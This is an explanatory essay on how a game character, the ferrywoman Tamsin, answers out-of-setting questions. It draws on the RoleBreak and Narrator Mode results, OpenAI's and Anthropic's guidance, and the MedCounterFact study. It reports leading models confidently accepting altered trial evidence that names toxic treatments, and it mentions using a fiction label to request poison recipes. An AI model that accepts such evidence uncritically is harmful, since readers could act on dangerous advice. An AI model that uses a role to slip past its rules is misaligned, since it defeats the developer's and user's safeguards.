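Whatever a developer does to the prompt or the weights, passengers will go on asking Tamsin about the moon and Einstein, and she has to answer them somehow. She has at least five kinds of reply:

| Kind of reply | "Is the moon up yet?" | "What do you make of Einstein?" |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't discuss that." | "I can't discuss that." |
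| Puzzlement | "Is the what up?" | "Who's he?" |
| Taking the word for something in her world | "Moon? She's not on till the late crossing." | "The cooper? He still owes me two coins." |
| Letting it into the story | "Just rising. We'll have light to steer by." | "He crossed with me last spring, scribbling all the way." |
| Stepping out of character | "(This world has no moon. Shall we add one?)" | "(Tamsin wouldn't know him. Do you want him in the story?)" |

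A flat refusal can't contradict the ferrywoman's world, because it makes no claim about it, but it sounds like a help desk and ends the subject. A real ferrywoman wouldn't refuse to discuss a word she had never heard, so the player can tell that somebody has put the topic off limits.

Puzzlement has much smaller drawbacks, and developers teach it when they train characters to show ignorance. The character's reply must not reveal outside knowledge, though. "I know nothing of twentieth-century physics" gives away both the century and the subject. The Song-dynasty cook who explained that tomatoes were not yet known in China made the same mistake. After three rounds of "Who's he?" Tamsin also seems dim, and a player who brought up Einstein was probably hoping for a fuller answer. If the passenger explains that the moon is a great lamp in the sky, Tamsin has heard of it from then on. The game's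 fact ledger should record that a passenger told her this, not that it is true.

It is livelier if Tamsin mistakes the word for something local, and the player can correct her or play along. But this invents facts. If she says Einstein is a cooper who owes her money, she has to remember him tomorrow. Asking "Is he the new cooper?" is nearly as funny and doesn't give her a new fact to remember.

Accepting the new element gives the player the most freedom but also puts the setting at the most risk. A rising moon contradicts a stated rule and makes the boatmen's lanterns pointless. Einstein's crossing breaks no stated rule, but it brings in a real person the author never included. Whether that matters depends on whose story it is. Someone writing a private story with a chatbot is in effect the author and can add a moon, but a player in a game whose plot needs dark nights can't. Hearsay is a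 useful compromise. If Tamsin says, "A man from the south swore they've a lamp in their sky. Drunk, I'd say," the player's idea enters the story without making the nights any brighter.

Stepping out is the clearest reply and the only one that offers the player an explicit choice, but it interrupts the scene. A developer can soften the interruption by moving the notice from Tamsin's lines to the screen around them. Figueiredo and Elumeze solved a different problem this way in their detective game. Players in a pilot study couldn't tell whether the characters were listening, so the developers added an indicator and a live transcript, and the characters didn't have to say they were listening.

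For most questions, puzzlement followed by a push back to the business at hand is a sensible default: "Who's he? Mind that rope."

### Keeping the story going

*RoleBreak* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why such questions make a model break character. One is "query sparsity". Training dialogues cover only a tiny part of what people might ask, so a character that has learned to be baffled by programming may still lecture on geology, or answer a programming question asked in another language. The other is "role-query conflict", in which the model is expected to follow its role and satisfy the user but cannot do both. Users sometimes cause this conflict by accident, or deliberately because they want a new storyline.

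To test this, the researchers hid the names of 50 characters and wrote or collected 1,013 questions. Some questions were outside the character's field or switched to another language. Others were about details missing from the character's profile or contradicted an altered version of it.

Tang and colleagues criticise methods that rely on refusal because, they argue, users often prefer the story to continue. This is plausible, since many people bring their own plot ideas to role-play, but the paper has no data from users to support it.

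An alternative, Narrator Mode, adds narration around the character. The model first expands a short profile into an outline of the character's background, behaviour and manner with people. After each question, it writes a brief passage about the scene, including the character's expression and mood, to give the character a reason for its response. It then writes the reply, checks it against the outline and the scene, and continues if the reply falls short. For Tamsin, the narration might be "She squints at the passenger, then up at the black sky," before she says, "Is the what up?", which moves the story on a little without adding a fact to her world.

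The table gives the share of replies that did not fit the character, and a score out of 5 for the coherence of the story:

| Method | Llama-3-8B, errors | Llama-3-8B, coherence | GPT-3.5, errors | GPT-3.5, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 59% | 3.45 | 48% | 4.13 |
| Protective scenes | 54% | 3.19 | – | – |
| Ditto | 44% | 3.22 | – | – |
| Self-reflection | 51% | 3.41 | 43% | 4.11 |
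| RoleFact | 40% | 3.14 | 37% | 3.36 |
| Narrator Mode | 41% | 3.78 | 36% | 4.21 |

Narrator Mode prevented about as many errors as RoleFact, which checks each claim in a draft, but it made the stories more coherent, while RoleFact made them less so. More than a third of the replies were still wrong, and both models tested are long out of date. Language models also did the grading, so the coherence scores can't replace players' opinions.

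Such grading can miss outside references, as one of the paper's successful samples shows. When asked about the aims of an organisation founded in 1963, the founding emperor of the Ming dynasty replies in Narrator Mode that it was "established long after my reign" and compares its aims with his own. The reply keeps the conversation going, but a man who died in 1398 can't know what people founded afterwards. Tang and colleagues also describe a failure in which the added narration led a character away from both its profile and the question. A developer who uses the method for Tamsin should include both faults in the final check.

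There is little evidence from players to compare with these scores. Figueiredo and Elumeze, whose players barely noticed how strict the prompts were, recommend firm limits for characters who give players the facts of a case and more freedom for those who improvise. By that reasoning, the harbour master who gives players their tasks should be puzzled by a question about Einstein, while a drunk at the stern could claim to have taught him. But the study did not ask players how they felt about either kind of answer.

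### When reality should win

A player may also ask about a real problem, such as "I took my heart pills twice this morning. Should I worry?" Tamsin has never seen a pill, so a puzzled reply would be in character, but it would be a terrible answer to someone who may need medical help. The game should break character and show a message telling the player to phone a doctor, pharmacist or poison helpline now, and an ambulance if they feel faint.

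"I've cut my hand and it won't stop bleeding" is harder, because it could come from the player or from the passenger. Let p be the chance that the player means it, c the cost of a needless interruption and L the cost of missing a real emergency. Stepping out is better when pL > (1 − p)c, or

p > c / (c + L)

If missing a real emergency is a thousand times as bad as spoiling a scene, the game should break character whenever the chance of a real emergency is above about 0.1%. In a game full of sword fights, this could mean an interruption at every minor injury, and players would soon stop reading the notices.

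Tamsin can often give good advice in her own voice: "Press a clean cloth on it, hard, and don't let up. If it won't stop, find a physician." People bleed in her world as they do in ours, so this advice is right whether the player or the player's character is hurt. A short note on the screen can also ask whether the player needs real help.

Advice that is right in the setting is wrong in reality only where a rule of the setting overrides a real fact. "If you go overboard, grab something iron" is good advice in Tamsin's world and would drown people in ours, but few adults would follow it. A false claim that sounds plausible is more dangerous. If the author decides that foxglove tea cures river fever, Tamsin will recommend it to every feverish passenger, and real foxglove can stop the heart. The author can avoid the problem by using an invented plant, such as "marrowmint", that players can't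 pick.

Some players may stop treating the game as fiction. A player might ask which train goes to the north landing, report giving up a medicine on Tamsin's advice, or ask her night after night whether she is real. No single remark proves this, because someone playing a passenger in a ghost story might also ask, "Are you real?" The reply "Real as the river" suits the ghost story but deceives a player who sincerely wants to know, and puzzlement or a comic misunderstanding would only confirm that player's belief. The model should say plainly that Tamsin is a fictional character played by a computer program, and it should not return to her voice in the next sentence. One statement probably won't undo a belief that has grown over months, so a service that sees these signs needs people who can follow up.

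### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026, with the guidance reorganised around five values. One of them is honesty, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). By that definition, "Iron floats" is hardly a lie when Tamsin says it, because a player who knows it is a game won't take it as a report of what the model knows.

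The Model Spec also ranks instructions in a "chain of command". In an earlier version (OpenAI, 2025), the root rules come first. They exist mainly to prevent serious harm, and nobody can override them. Below them come OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and finally guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this order fundamentally unchanged, though the new explanation of root rules puts less emphasis on physical harm.

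In Tamsin's game, the developer's instruction to play a ferrywoman therefore outranks a player's demand that she explain relativity, and neither the developer nor the player can use the role to get round a root rule. If the same person gives two conflicting instructions, the later one takes precedence. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still applies, according to the 2025 text. A player who set up the game can end it by saying so, but not with a stray remark.

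A developer's order never to leave the role could still prevent a player from getting needed help. OpenAI has committed to giving people easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information" in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages developers who build on its models to do the same but does not require it. Tamsin's developer should therefore write into her instructions that she can leave the role when a player needs help.

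*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, published by Anthropic in January 2026) applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, so role-play that a user has set up does not count as lying. Claude should still never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. When a life is at risk, it should point the user to emergency services or basic safety information, regardless of the developer's instructions.

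Anthropic's document relies more on judgement than on rules. Askell and Carlsmith worry about what a model would learn from following a rule such as "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" even when it didn't help the person. The model might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. A Tamsin who broke off at every mention of a wound would be following a similar rule.

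Both companies' guidance depends on recognising when a player is sincere, which is the hard part. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The bleeding hand is one. The new text does warn against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, which favours asking the player over guessing. It also has the model seek clarification where necessary and cover both readings of an ambiguous request where it can, as Tamsin's advice about the clean cloth does.

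### False evidence that models accept

Tamsin's sunken bar came from a model that relied on its stored knowledge over its context. In medicine, models can make the opposite mistake. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedCounterFact, a set of questions that ask a model to read reports of randomised controlled trials and judge how well one treatment works compared with another. The researchers replaced the real treatments in both the questions and the reports with four kinds of substitute, ranging from unknown words to toxic substances.

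The leading models in the study overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence at face value, even when it was dangerous or implausible, and answered confidently without any warning. This fits the finding by Pandere and colleagues that even tuned models readily follow a coherent false passage, since a trial report is coherent and full of convincing detail.

Some acceptances were reasonable. An unknown word could be the name of a new drug, and a model that rejected every treatment it had not heard of would be useless for reading recent research. But when the treatment is a toxic substance, the model has good reason to doubt the report, and the reader could be harmed. Mo and colleagues suggest that a boundary between following the context and protecting the reader may be prudent, and that current models arguably put too much weight on following the context.

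The same readiness is useful to a game developer. A model that accepts a trial of a poison should also readily accept that iron floats, at least when the description explains this at length. Making models more sceptical of medical evidence could make them worse at playing Tamsin if the scepticism spread to fiction.

### Telling fiction from false evidence

In Jeripity Venkata's test, an explicit instruction could switch a model from obedience to scepticism, though the effect was weak in some models. Without such an instruction, the model has to work out from other signals which attitude is right.

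The most useful signal is probably where a statement came from. Tamsin's developer wrote "Iron floats on water" into her instructions, whereas a clinical trial usually reaches a model through a search tool or a pasted document. OpenAI gives tool results and quoted text no authority to issue instructions unless someone with more authority grants it. That rule covers commands, not facts, but a developer could extend it by stating that only the setting description may override real-world facts. A passenger who argues that a solid bar must have sunk then could not change the setting's rules. Retrieved lore would need a label, since it otherwise looks like any other search result to the model.

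Explicitly labeling the setting as fictional also helps. In an ordinary conversation, floating iron is a false premise, and OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle those, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The label identifies this premise as a rule of the game, much like the marker that helped the small networks trained by Yamin and colleagues. But anyone can write "this is fiction" above a request for real poison recipes, so the label should let a model say that iron floats without changing what it refuses to help with.

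The model should also consider the consequences of its answer. In its new Model Spec, OpenAI tells the model to assume its actions have real side effects unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation. When Tamsin sells a passenger some dried leaves, nothing normally happens outside the game, but the same line could place an order if the developer has connected her to a real shop. The model should be equally careful with questions about the player's own body, because the player may act on the answer.

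These signals can conflict, and a model that is also producing Tamsin's dialect may miss them. A separate call could first check only whether the player might be asking about real life. A preliminary question helped GPT-4o respect a character's limits in the test by Han and colleagues, and one may help here too, although that experiment didn't involve people who needed medical help.

An author can test a model's judgement with three prompts about the foxglove tea. In the first, Tamsin's description includes the cure, and a feverish passenger asks her for help. She should offer the tea, and a model that refuses can't play her. In the second, the description is the same, but the player writes that their own daughter has a fever and there is foxglove in the garden. The model should leave the story and warn them not to use it. In the third, there is no game, and the model is given a clinical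 trial report that says the tea works. Recommending foxglove would be dangerous in both the second and third cases.
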